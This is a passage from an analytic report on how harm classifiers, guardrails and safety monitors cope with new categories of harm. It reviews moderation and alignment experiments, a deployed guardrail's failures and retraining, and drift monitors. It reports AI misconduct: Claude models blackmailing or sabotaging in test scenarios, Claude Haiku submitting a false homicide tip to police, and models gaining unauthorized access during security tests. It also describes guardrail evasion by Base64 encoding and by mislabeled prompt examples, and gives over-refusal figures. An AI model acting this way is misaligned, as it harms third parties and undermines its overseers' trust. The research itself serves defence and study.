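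In *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All*, Zhang, Zhang and Mi (2025) give a clear example of how much a model can draw on its earlier training. They gave Llama 3, a language model from Meta, a prompt with labeled examples and asked it to classify new texts, without further training. The harmful examples were spam text messages and negative sentences from film reviews, not toxic comments. Yet once the prompt contained enough examples, the model flagged more than 98% of the toxic comments in the test.

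The model probably already associated racial slurs with harm, because examples of spam and bad reviews can't have taught it what is wrong with a slur. The examples more likely indicated that it should flag unpleasant texts. Some of the 98% may also come from a general tendency to flag too much, since prompts that mixed several kinds of harm produced more false alarms than prompts about one kind.

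Zhang and colleagues then tried to make the model accept toxic comments by labeling a few of them harmless in the prompt. One or two were enough when the prompt contained little else. With more examples of spam and negative reviews, the model went back to flagging toxic comments, although labeling four or more toxic comments harmless usually prevented this. The researchers attribute the model's default of flagging toxic comments to its "pre-existing knowledge".

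Pretraining could also explain part of the difference among meme detectors. When Saha and colleagues fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on the COVID-19 memes, it averaged 62.7 on the three other collections, compared with 46.2 for ProCap. But it scored 48.9 on the political memes, slightly below ProCap.

Knowledge from pretraining doesn't guarantee the right verdict, though. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrail models on harms drawn from official policies in eight fields. One version of Google's ShieldGemma scored between 36 and 43 on social media but only 1.9 on finance and 2.8 on law. Google built it on a language model whose pretraining text must have covered insider trading and forged evidence. IBM's Granite Guardian scored 90.4 on finance and 80.2 on law, so high scores were possible.

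Some guardrail developers may never have meant their models to flag misconduct in finance or law. But the guardrail WildGuard scored 86.5 on finance and 76.4 on law, although its training data, WildGuardMix, has no topic devoted to either. The data's examples of fraud and other illegal activities probably helped, as related examples should with a new category.

The held-out results are still useful because they show that developers can maintain a filter without labeled examples of every subject. But they can't show what a classifier would do with a new factor. Researchers need labeled cases to test on, so they have to choose a harm that people already recognize. By then, people have usually written about it, and models have learned from what they wrote. Even copyright, the closest to a new factor in these tests, is the subject of many articles and legal notices.

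A better test would also keep the harm out of pretraining, as Mayilvahanan and colleagues did with sketches and paintings when they trained CLIP. Researchers could pretrain a model only on text written before people knew about the harm. For example, they could use text from before the first reports of injuries from swallowed magnets, fine-tune the model on ordinary toy inspections, and then give it a description of the magnet set.

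## Experiments that compare teaching by cases with teaching by rules

Pretraining can teach a language model about harm, but not what a particular forum or company forbids. People can teach it those prohibitions with past decisions or written rules, and a few experiments compare the two methods. AI laboratories have also tested whether stated principles help a model in situations unlike its training examples.

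### Judging a comment by fifteen earlier ones

Chen and Zhang call their method case law grounding. The version they published in 2025 has three steps. Suppose a forum about games receives a comment inviting readers to join a chat server for a Roblox game. A program converts the comment into a list of numbers representing its meaning and retrieves the fifteen past comments whose numbers are closest. The evaluator, who may be a person or a language model, marks each of the fifteen as a precedent for the new comment or as inapplicable. The program then gives the new comment the most common verdict among the precedents. If there is a tie, it uses the verdict on the closest precedent.

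The experiments used two tasks. In one, evaluators decided whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit forums, and the right answer was what the forum's moderators had done. In the other, they rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, and the right answer was the average rating from a particular group of people. The evaluators were 95 people and GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. Some worked from past decisions, and others worked from the forum's published rules or from written guidelines for rating toxicity. The table gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points, from using past decisions instead of written guidelines.

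| Whose judgments the evaluator had to match | Gain for people | Gain for the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Moderators of r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| Moderators of r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| Moderators of r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 | 10.6 |
| People who had seen toxic posts but never been targets | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| People who had been targets of toxic posts | 19.1 | 20.8 |

The gains on r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their quarrels, could easily be due to chance. Chen and Zhang suspect that precedents made less difference there because the forum tolerates many doubtful comments. The other gains are large, though the human results for the forums come from only ten comments on r/Coronavirus, twenty on r/Games and thirty on r/AmItheAsshole.

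The precedents and the new comments were random samples from the same collections, so the experiment mainly tests new variants of the kinds of comments people had already judged. It also counted an answer as right if it matched the decision of the moderators or raters, whether or not the comment would have hurt anyone. Past decisions have an advantage on that measure because they reflect moderators' habits that the forums' published rules leave out.

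The gains for people also depended on making the precedents binding. After marking the precedents, each participant gave a personal verdict, which could differ from the count. In the four groups where counting clearly beat the guidelines, these personal verdicts did not significantly beat them. On r/AmItheAsshole, counting did not clearly beat the guidelines, but the personal verdicts beat them by 20 points.

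Retrieving more cases improved accuracy, but the gains leveled off at about three cases for one group of raters and five for r/Coronavirus. For r/Games, accuracy was still improving at ten. With very few cases, results were erratic, partly because sometimes none of the retrieved comments had the right verdict, so choosing among them could not produce it.

### Building a store of cases

A new AI system may have no past decisions to retrieve, unlike a forum with years of moderation decisions. Chen and Zhang worked on this problem with Feng and colleagues in the 2023 proposal for case repositories. Under that proposal, experts name the facts that matter, a language model varies them, and the public judges the resulting cases.

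For legal advice, the team began with 33 cases and held six workshops with 20 legal experts. In one case, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks what legal strategy to adopt. The experts wanted to know, among other things, whether children play the games and whether advertisers also collect data. GPT-4 then wrote one version in which the advertisers collect nothing, another in which they collect data separately, and a third in which they share it with the company. Members of the public would rate five kinds of response, from a refusal to a detailed answer, for appropriateness and for harm to themselves and to others who asked the same question, and could also edit the cases. The proposal reports no test of whether a model judges better when it consults such a repository.

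### Long rules against short rules with examples

In 2024 OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about detailed written safety rules before it answers. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* that such rules can be too rigid. For example, a model told to refuse all requests for cyberattacks would refuse to help a teacher who wants students to attack a simple website hosted for the class. They suggest that example cases can better show when context makes a request acceptable.

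Each of three models responded to 313 harmful requests, first without safety instructions, then with a long set of rules covering twelve kinds of hazard, and then with a short rule plus example cases. The short rule was to "reflect well on social norms and applicable law". The scores below run from 0 to 100, and a higher score means the model gave more useful help with harmful requests.

| Model | No safety instructions | Long rules | Short rule plus cases |
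|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 0.64 | 2.28 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | 1.20 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Deepthought-8B | 7.02 | 1.20 | 0.24 |

The version with cases did best every time, but some of the differences amount to only a few requests. Based on the percentages Jin and colleagues report, LLaMA-3-8B complied with about two of the 313 requests when given no instructions, eight when given the long rules and one when given the cases. For Deepthought-8B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, the numbers were about nineteen, five and one, so the long rules already prevented most of its failures.

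Jin and colleagues also checked for wrongful refusals using the 250 harmless requests in XSTest, including one about how to "eliminate" jobs at a company. The long rules made all three models less helpful on these requests.

They then fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B and Deepthought-8B on 500 examples of safety reasoning, based on either the detailed rules or the short rule and cases. Training with cases again gave lower harm scores than training with rules, 0.32 against 0.87 for LLaMA-3-8B and 0.32 against 2.12 for Deepthought-8B. It also caused fewer wrongful refusals than training with rules, though more than no training.

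Case-augmented deliberative alignment is meant to fix this problem using reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty). The model loses a point for complying with a harmful request, gains a point for refusing with reasons, and gets nothing for refusing without reasons.

| Share of harmless requests refused | LLaMA-3-8B | Deepthought-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 12.0% | 11.2% |
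| Fine-tuning on case-based reasoning | 14.8% | 13.4% |
| Case-augmented deliberative alignment | 10.9% | 8.8% |

The improvement over no extra training is about three requests out of 250 for one model and six for the other. Jin and colleagues didn't apply the same reinforcement learning to the long rules, so the improvement may come more from the reinforcement learning than from the cases.

### Do long lists distract from unlisted harms?

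Jin and colleagues explain their results by saying that a long list makes a model concentrate on the listed hazards and neglect others. If they are right, an evaluator with a list of known harms could be worse at recognizing a new category of harm than one without a list.

None of their experiments isolates this effect. They replaced the long rules with the short one and added cases at the same time, without testing either change alone, so either could explain the improvement. They also didn't compare scores on listed and unlisted harms. Their list ranges from violent crime to copyright and elections, so the test may have contained few unlisted harms.

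The one printed example of a failure in this experiment seems to have a different cause. A user asked LLaMA-3-8B about the assassination techniques of professional hitmen. Violent crime is the first hazard on the list, but the model concluded that the request broke none of the rules and gave an answer it called informative and educational. The rules permit educational discussion of hazards, so the model may have applied that exception too broadly.

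Jin and colleagues also print an abridged version of the prompt that led the same model to refuse. The printed part contains no example case, only an instruction to think about whether the request is safe. Perhaps a small model does better when instructed to consider safety directly than when it has to interpret several pages of policy.

Researchers could test the explanation by deleting violence from the list and asking the model for help with violence. If the remaining list distracts the model, the model should do worse than one with no list.

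### Adding reasons to examples

The best evidence for teaching reasons comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of how to stop models from misbehaving when they act on their own. The researchers placed Claude models in fictional situations where a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime.

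They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining such opportunities. The rate of misbehavior fell only from 22% to 15%, although the examples closely resembled the test. They then used examples in which the AI also discussed its ethical reasons for declining, and the rate fell to about 3%. The AI did the right thing in both sets of examples, so the large difference suggests that a model learns much more from a correct verdict when it comes with a reason. However, the reasons may not explain the whole difference, because the prompts used to produce them also encouraged honesty and caution, which may have changed the examples in other ways.

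Another set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, looked quite different from the test. This set was about 1/28 the size of the largest set of close imitations, yet it reduced misbehavior just as much, to about 1%. It also gave the best overall result on a broader assessment of misbehavior. Much of the benefit came from a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out the values the company wants its models to have. Without that step, the rate of misbehavior on the test was 19%.

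Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. None of the stories targeted blackmail, but the training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

These results strongly support teaching principles, but they don't show that principles can replace cases. The advice examples are cases with reasons attached, and Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching principles and demonstrating good behavior together works best. Companies already combine values with specific instructions. For example, OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* describes a guide to model behavior that covers both background values and explicit rules.

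The tests also involve familiar wrongs. Pretraining text contains plenty of disapproval of blackmail, but being in a position to commit it was new to Claude. In this report's terms, this situation is closer to a new form than to a new factor.

Other researchers supply the principle when the model is used. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) describes training models to reason about any principles they are given. For principles left out of training, judges preferred the trained models' answers in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with models that only had the principles in their instructions. When the other models were also told to reflect on the principles, the range was 66.8% to 86.9%. The advantage extended to medical and financial principles. An organization could therefore write a principle about a new harm and use it without retraining the model, but only after someone had discovered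 the harm.

### Weaker results far from the training material

Several laboratories have tried midtraining, with mixed results. In this extra stage, a model learns from specially written documents after pretraining and before it learns to act as an assistant. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) compared three models. One received about 230,000 documents describing AIs that behave well, another received the same number describing AIs that behave badly, and the third received none. All three then learned to solve reasoning problems, without any safety training.

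On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the models ranked in the expected order. In ordinary conversations, the two models given the documents scored about the same. When the models acted as agents, the three did not differ significantly. On one benchmark of concern for human well-being, the model given documents about badly behaved AIs even did better than the one given documents about good ones.

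The documents were mostly accounts of particular choices, though they also explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. The experiment therefore tests something closer to cases than to principles, and OpenAI suggests trying documents that teach a model its rules or show it reasoning about them. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* reports better results from combining documents with conversations. Researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash documents about its intended traits and then fine-tuned it on conversations that demonstrated them. The conversations instilled the traits, which the model showed even in situations unlike the training examples.

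### Rules that nobody demonstrated

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) sets its test in an invented world, which largely avoids the problem that a model may already know the answer from pretraining. In this world, AI dispatchers assign crews to trading voyages under a charter with seven rules. The charter is meant to share out the work fairly, for instance by favoring qualified crews that have had fewer voyages that year. A dispatcher who cares only about profit picks the cheapest crew.

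Researchers gave some models documents about all seven rules of the charter, then fine-tuned all the models on examples that used only five of the rules. The models learned those five whether or not they had read the documents. Their performance on the other two rules shows how much the documents added.

| Model | Followed the undemonstrated rules without charter documents | With charter documents |
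|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 19% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 37% |

Reading about a rule clearly helped, but the models still broke the two undemonstrated rules about half the time or more. The documents also contained worked examples of those rules, and when Baines and colleagues replaced the examples with descriptions, the benefit shrank in both models. In a similar experiment with an invented programming language, fine-tuning on some of its rules made models less likely to follow the others.

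Principles did better when the examples were ambiguous. In another experiment, the charter and profit favored the same crew in all 8,192 fine-tuning examples, so the examples fit either motive, much as a filter's training examples can fit two rules about gambling. When the motives later conflicted, a model that had read about the charter followed it 90% of the time, while one that had read about profit-seeking dispatchers chose profit 92% of the time.

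However, Baines and colleagues undid this by changing 164 of the examples, or 2%, to favor profit over the charter. The model that had been given text about the charter then followed it only 13% of the time, although its answers in conversation still showed knowledge of the rules and endorsed them. A small number of badly labeled examples could therefore remove much of the effect of a company's carefully written principles, and asking the model about those principles might not reveal the problem.

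Baines and colleagues caution that they ran most versions of the experiment only once and that leading laboratories may have better methods. They also measured whether models follow arbitrary rules about crews, but rules about harm might be easier to extend to new situations because a model can often infer why they matter.

### When no retrieved case applies

None of these experiments tests what an evaluator does when even the nearest precedent is irrelevant. In case law grounding, an evaluator can mark all fifteen retrieved cases as inapplicable, in effect finding that no precedent applies, but can't abstain. The program treats the result as a tie with no votes and uses the nearest case to decide, even though the evaluator marked it inapplicable.

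Suppose the app reviewer used this method on the undemanding chatbot that leaves its users impatient with their friends. The nearest case in her files might be the map app. She marks that case inapplicable because nobody expects a map to affect friendships, and she marks all her other cases inapplicable too. The program then accepts the chatbot because she once accepted the map app.

Chen and Zhang don't report how often their evaluators rejected every case. This may have been rare, since the precedents came from the same collections as the new comments. The other experiments don't supply the missing evidence. When Jin and colleagues knew the kind of hazard, they chose example cases to suit it, and they report no trial with unsuitable cases. In the work on reflective reasoning, the researchers supplied the principle the model was supposed to apply.

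Chen and Zhang's data could provide a first answer, because their human participants gave personal verdicts whether or not they had accepted any precedents. If a participant rejected all fifteen precedents, the researchers could compare that person's verdict with the verdict from the nearest case. But they might find very few examples, because they have only ten to thirty comments from each forum.

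## Harm classifiers in service when new categories appear

A deployed filter receives requests that no researcher selected, including some on subjects its developers never considered. Ming and colleagues followed the first months in service of one such filter, the Sangfor guardrail that let through a bank's gambling requests.

Sangfor put the guardrail into production on March 30, 2026. It is a small language model with 1.7 billion parameters, and the company had trained it on about 200,000 labeled records in Chinese and English. By June, 15 kinds of harmful request had slipped past it and needed fixing. Ming and colleagues describe six. Three were new forms, such as a request for explosives rewritten in classical Chinese. The other three were new categories:

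- Territorial-sovereignty misinformation is a false claim about which country a place belongs to. One message called the Chinese city of Chongqing a South Korean municipality and asked whether its hot pot should now contain Korean chili paste.
- Physical-harm misinformation is dangerous safety advice. One message recommended turning on an exhaust fan during a gas leak, which can ignite the gas.
- Gambling facilitation is help with betting or cheating. One user asked which betting system was more scientific for the dice game Sic Bo.

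Ming and colleagues built a test for each category from live traffic, adding harmless messages written by Sangfor's staff where the traffic had too few. The last column below shows the score a program would get by flagging every message, calculated from the counts.

| Category | Harmful messages | Harmless messages | Guardrail's F1 | F1 from flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial-sovereignty misinformation | 2,034 | 1,795 | 21.56 | 69.4 |
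| Physical-harm misinformation | 128 | 56 | 60.96 | 82.1 |
| Gambling facilitation | 357 | 399 | 52.42 | 64.2 |

The guardrail did worse than indiscriminate flagging on all three. It caught 152 of the 357 harmful gambling requests (42.58%) and wrongly flagged 71 of the 399 harmless messages.

These tests probably make the guardrail look worse than it was in ordinary use. Ming and colleagues say they collected harmful messages it had let through and harmless ones it had wrongly flagged. The guardrail got more than half of the gambling test right, so that test can't consist only of mistakes, but mistakes are likely to be overrepresented. The 42.58% is therefore not an estimate of the share of gambling requests it caught at the bank.

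### Did one new category help with the next?

Sangfor added the new threats to the training data one at a time, and Ming and colleagues tested every version on every category, including those it hadn't yet been trained on.

| Latest addition to the training data | Territorial | Physical harm | Gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original version) | 21.56 | 60.96 | 52.42 |
| Classical-Chinese disguises | 24.62 | 71.29 | 58.05 |
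| Territorial misinformation | 98.98 | 70.00 | 55.46 |
| Physical-harm misinformation | 98.85 | 99.21 | 59.97 |
| Gambling facilitation | 99.36 | 99.61 | 98.61 |

Although two of the categories share the name "misinformation", thousands of examples about territory did not improve the score on dangerous advice, which fell from 71.29 to 70.00. This isn't very surprising, since knowing that Chongqing is in China doesn't help anyone see that a fan can ignite gas. Examples of both kinds of misinformation barely changed the gambling score either.

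This looks much worse than the laboratory results for LEG, which did almost as well on three of its four deleted topics as with full training. But Sangfor's list of 15 threats included only subjects on which the guardrail had failed. If it correctly blocked requests on some other new subject, no customer complained and nobody added that subject to the list. The study therefore shows how badly a guardrail can do on a new category, but not how often it does badly.

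Larger models didn't avoid the problem. Ming and colleagues trained three other language models on the original data, and the largest, with 8 billion parameters, scored 47.51 on gambling, slightly below Sangfor's own model. The larger model's pretraining data almost certainly included text about gambling, but that didn't make it flag requests for help with gambling.

### Other guardrails on the same messages

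Ming and colleagues also tested guardrails that anyone can download. The table shows how the largest version of each scored on Aegis 2.0, a general safety benchmark, and on CHi-S, a Chinese one.

| Guardrail | Aegis 2.0 | CHi-S | Territorial | Physical harm | Gambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.83 | 95.59 | 21.24 | 55.37 | 63.23 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 85.77 | 95.95 | 10.60 | 88.79 | 84.24 |
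| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 76.93 | 75.47 | 0.88 | 66.67 | 28.78 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 75.46 | 78.10 | 0.10 | 63.83 | 8.58 |

A good score on a general benchmark did not guarantee a good score on a particular category of harm. Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard scored almost the same on both general benchmarks but differed by 21 points on gambling and 33 points on physical harm.

Language explains some of the low scores. The test messages are in Chinese and English, and Ming and colleagues note that LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma were designed mainly for English. But language can't explain Qwen3Guard's results, because Qwen3Guard performs very well on the Chinese benchmark.

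YuFeng-XGuard's developers may already have had examples of gambling and bad safety advice. If so, these categories were new to Sangfor's case base but not to theirs.

### A harm that a regulator defines

The territorial category is a different kind of test from the other two. Sangfor sorts harms into ten classes that follow the content rules of the country where customers use the guardrail. Its national security class already mentions violations of territorial sovereignty, so the prohibition existed before this gap appeared. The company lacked examples of people violating it in casual questions about hot pot.

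The hot pot question counts as harmful because an authority has decided that such claims are unacceptable. No record of injuries or losses would have revealed it as harmful, and in many countries a filter that let it through would be working correctly. ShieldGemma's score of 0.10 may therefore reflect Google's policy more than the model's ability to recognize harm. The advice about the gas leak, however, could kill someone in any country.

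Gambling is in between, since it can ruin people but is legal in many places. Physical-harm misinformation is therefore the clearest test of whether the guardrail could recognize a new kind of danger, but it includes only 184 messages.

### Retraining within a day

Once Sangfor's security staff confirm a new category, they collect at least 30 examples and write a description of what belongs in it. Under the description for gambling, a text is harmful if it serves gambling, but not if it only mentions the subject.

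The remaining steps are mostly automatic. Three large language models, including GPT-5, write about 4,000 new messages on the subject, half of them harmful. A harmless message might be a question about how banks can detect illegal money flows. Another program checks the labels against the description. The system then keeps every message that the current guardrail misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, plus a sample of the easier ones. It trains a new guardrail on these messages and the data from earlier rounds.

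This takes about 16 hours, including two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours when Sangfor's staff did everything by hand. The first version trained on each category scored between 98.6 and 99.2 on that category. On gambling, the new guardrail caught 353 of the 357 harmful requests and raised six false alarms. Its scores on general benchmarks changed little overall.

The results are impressive and the method is clearly useful, but the guardrail didn't learn a new category from 30 precedents alone. People had already explained what made the messages harmful, and the language models supplied details about baccarat and poker from their training. They could supply less about a harm that nobody had written about. Sangfor's one failure among the 15 threats, an attack in a language with little training text, suggests this limit. After two failed attempts, the company handed it back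 to its staff.

Several of the researchers work for Sangfor, the lead author did the work as an intern there, and the team chose which six threats to present. The 30 starting examples came from the same traffic as the test messages, so the two sets may share customers and phrasing, though no message appears in both. The team has published the test sets, so others can at least check the scores.

The 16 hours start when staff begin confirming a failure, so they exclude the earlier time when harmful requests were getting through and nobody at Sangfor knew.

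### Measuring how unfamiliar a message is

To shorten that time, Sangfor added a novelty score, which measures how far a message is from the training examples in meaning. As in PolicyMem, a program represents each message as an arrow (a list of numbers), and messages with similar meanings get arrows that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Subtracting it from 1 gives the cosine distance. The novelty score is the average cosine distance from the message to its ten nearest training examples:

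s(x) = (1/10) × Σ (1 − cos(x, x′)), summed over the ten nearest examples x′

Suppose a request about baccarat has ten nearest neighbors with the following similarities:

| Number of neighbors | Cosine similarity | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Its novelty score is (4 × 0.40 + 4 × 0.45 + 2 × 0.50)/10 = 0.44. A slightly reworded refund scam might have ten neighbors with a similarity of 0.85, for a score of 0.15.

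To set the cutoff, the system scores every training example against the others and takes the value that 99% of the scores fall below. If the cutoff is 0.35, it flags the baccarat request but not the scam.

Even if traffic looked exactly like the training data, about 1% of it would exceed the cutoff, or 10,000 messages a day for a service that handles a million. Sangfor's system therefore groups similar flagged messages and shows staff only groups of at least 30. Staff then decide whether each group is a new kind of harm, a harmless new subject, or noise.

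Collecting 30 messages that contain a rare harm may take a long time. Physical-harm misinformation was rare in Sangfor's live traffic, so its test set is small.

The score also measures how unusual the subject is, not whether the message is dangerous. If the training data contain correct advice about gas leaks, wrong advice about gas leaks will probably be close to it and get a low score. The magnet set would get a low score too, because it resembles ordinary construction sets. Retraining can make this worse, because once the guardrail has been retrained on gambling, a new harm involving gambling will no longer look unfamiliar.

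Ming and colleagues say that new categories are discovered mainly through customers, as happened at the bank. They don't report how many the novelty score detected first.

### Why AdaptiveGuard never adapted

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a guardrail that retrains itself whenever it encounters unfamiliar input. It is designed to handle disguised requests, which can get past a guardrail even when the harm is well known. In the paper's preliminary test, LlamaGuard caught 72 of 100 harmful requests in plain language, but only 12 when the same requests were encoded in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits.

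AdaptiveGuard also converts each message into numbers. It measures the message's distance from the average safe training example and from the average unsafe one, allowing for how much the training examples normally vary. If the numbers vary independently, it divides each deviation by its usual spread before combining them. For example, a message that deviates by 4 on a number with a usual spread of 2, and by 2 on a number with a usual spread of 0.5, has a distance of √(2² + 4²) ≈ 4.5. The guardrail treats the message as unfamiliar and updates itself only if the smaller of the two distances exceeds a cutoff.

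In tests by Yang and colleagues, AdaptiveGuard's detector recognized 95.5% of disguised requests of kinds it hadn't seen. But when Ming and colleagues tried it on Sangfor's threats, it never flagged either kind of misinformation. AdaptiveGuard therefore didn't adapt to them, and its scores stayed at 18.80 for territorial claims and 70.05 for physical harm.

The messages looked ordinary to AdaptiveGuard because they were written in plain language. Its developers had trained it to recognize unfamiliar input using disguised requests, such as blocks of code or strings of random letters, with plain language as the contrast. A calm sentence about an exhaust fan does not resemble those disguised requests.

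The detector fired on the gambling requests, so a system designed to catch disguises can also flag a new category as unusual. However, it marked only 20% to 60% of the messages for each threat where it fired. Ming and colleagues gave it the full set of training messages anyway, and it scored 86.35 on gambling, far above Sangfor's original guardrail but below the retrained one.

### Watching the scores for signs of change

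Another approach is to monitor a classifier's scores in bulk. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tests a monitor that compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed sample of earlier ones. The monitor finds the cutoff where the share of scores below it differs most between the two groups, and raises an alarm if that difference is too large. If 90% of the earlier scores were below 0.2 but only 60% of the recent ones are, the difference at that cutoff is 30 percentage points.

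Leong ran 800 trials with four classifiers and five kinds of change, including paraphrased requests, Singlish, and known jailbreaks. Each trial began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 of the new kind. The monitor detected the change properly in 694 trials, or 86.8%. Detection took about 40 messages on average with the shorter window. In the other trials, the monitor raised an alarm too early or also raised one on a comparison stream where nothing had changed.

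These conditions strongly favored the monitor because the new prompts were mostly harmful and replaced the harmless ones all at once. In a simulation where harmful messages arrived at a steady low rate, they had to make up 20% of traffic before the monitor caught them in at least 80% of trials. A test that adds up small deviations over time could detect a rate of 4% but needed about 930 messages.

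Harmless code, stories and longer conversations also set off false alarms. When Leong mixed them in, one classifier's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%.

A more basic difficulty is that the monitor uses only the classifier's scores. If a classifier confidently rates gambling requests as harmless, their scores will look just like those of harmless messages. Leong found a similar problem with 22 harmful prompts altered to evade one of the classifiers. That classifier's monitor missed them in 38 of 40 trials.

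### What happened when the classifier could abstain

Leong also tested a way for classifiers to abstain after an alarm. For each message, the system lists every verdict that seems plausible given past labeled cases. If the list contains exactly one verdict, the system gives it, and otherwise it abstains. The list is meant to include the right verdict 90% of the time, a share known as coverage.

Coverage was close to 90% before the change in traffic and often fell sharply afterwards. Leong tried to restore it by giving more weight to past cases that resembled the new messages. The table shows approximate coverage after the change, without and with this reweighting, calculated from Leong's reported losses and gains.

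| Classifier | Known jailbreaks | Paraphrased requests | Adversarial suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 83% → 99% | 40% → 79% | 59% → 61% |
| Text-Moderation | 79% → 81% | 37% → 37% | 90% → 90% |
| Llama Guard | 54% → 56% | 18% → 19% | 63% → 73% |
| ShieldGemma | 69% → 77% | 19% → 20% | 47% → 53% |

Coverage fell in 11 of the 12 combinations, and reweighting brought it back to 90% in only one of them. For three of the four classifiers, reweighting had almost no effect.

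To find past cases that resemble the new messages, the system trains a second classifier to tell old from new. This classifier had a few hundred examples, each described by hundreds or thousands of numbers, so it could separate the two groups perfectly. It therefore scored every past case as unlike the new messages, and the system gave all the past cases the same minimum weight, which is equivalent to not reweighting them.

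Leong partly fixed this by compressing each description to 32 numbers. On the known jailbreaks, coverage rose to about 89% for both Llama Guard and ShieldGemma. But this can work only if some past cases resemble the new ones, and a new category may have no past cases close enough.

The test was harsh in one respect, because all the past cases used to set up the system were harmless and all the new ones were harmful. Leong didn't measure how often the system abstained, so the one successful recovery may have required sending many messages to a person.

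### A monitor that looks inside the classifier

Sandoval and Topcu (2026) report the most encouraging results in *Regime-Conditional Verification*. Their monitor reads the classifier's internal state, the numbers it computes to reach a verdict. A small program trained on labeled examples estimates how likely each verdict is to be wrong under the operator's own policy. The monitor raises an alarm when an unusual number of verdicts are doubtful.

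They tested the monitor on Llama Guard with ten categories of harm that they had kept out of the added program's training. In each run, messages from one category gradually increased from none to 30% of traffic. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the category had reached 11.5% of traffic. By then, about 420 messages from that category would have arrived. The monitor also raised false alarms on 14 of 90 streams with no new category.

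After an alarm, the researchers retrained the added program on more messages, which a language model had labeled under the operator's policy. In 79 of 100 episodes, the system then met its earlier standard, usually after 600 labels. But the update caught a larger share of harmful messages than the program it replaced in only 44 of those 79. In many of the others, the old program must already have been doing about as well, so the 79 successes are not strong evidence that the system could learn new categories quickly.

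The ten categories were new to the added program but probably not to Llama Guard, whose developers had trained it on a broad list of harms. Its internal state may therefore have contained signs of harm that a truly new category wouldn't produce. A monitor that reads only Llama Guard's scores also detected all ten in every run, slightly later and with no false alarms, which suggests that the categories weren't very hard to detect.

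Sandoval and Topcu also ran five sequences in which they introduced several categories one after another, updating the monitor's baseline for normal traffic each time. In two of the sequences, a later category raised no alarm (material harm in one, fraud in the other). An update starts only after an alarm, so these categories produced no new labels, and there was no way to tell how much harm had got through.

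### Harmful actions by AI agents

People can also be slow to notice harmful actions by AI agents, because those actions may leave traces only on someone else's website. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites.

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing practice tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. It filled in the tip form, claiming to remember someone near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't prohibit submitting forms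 in general.

Giving the police false information is an old offense, so this tip was a known harm in a new form. Anyone reading the message would have recognized it. But Anthropic didn't discover the tip until September 28, 72 days later, and told the police in October. The police had the tip in their records all along. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, so the department didn't know about it until Anthropic got in touch.

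Databases of AI incidents could help show how often such events are new, but that would depend on how broadly they define their categories. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs a monitor that labels events as incidents or hazards. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers an earlier case, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during security tests. The event has many precedents if the category is "unauthorized access", but it would have very few if the category were "unauthorized access by an AI model during its own safety test".

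Anthropic has since built software to block actions like the ones it reported, and Bot Mutiny notes that the software stopped all of them in the company's tests on those cases. The company has also turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is satisfied that its monitoring works. For now, that protects outside websites from the evaluations even if a model does something nobody thought to put on the list.

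## How courts treated harms that no earlier case described

A filter can let a new kind of harm through unnoticed. But when someone sues over such a harm, a court has to rule on it, and higher courts usually explain their rulings in writing. Lawyers call a case one of first impression when no binding decision answers the question it raises. Courts in one state don't bind those in another, so a question can be new in Georgia years after New York has settled it.

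When no earlier case describes a harm, judges often look for a principle behind their own earlier decisions and ask whether it extends to the new facts. They may also borrow a rule from a related area of law, or adopt the reasoning of a court in another state or country. If none of this persuades them, they can reject the claim and leave the problem to the legislature.

### From mislabeled poison to a car wheel

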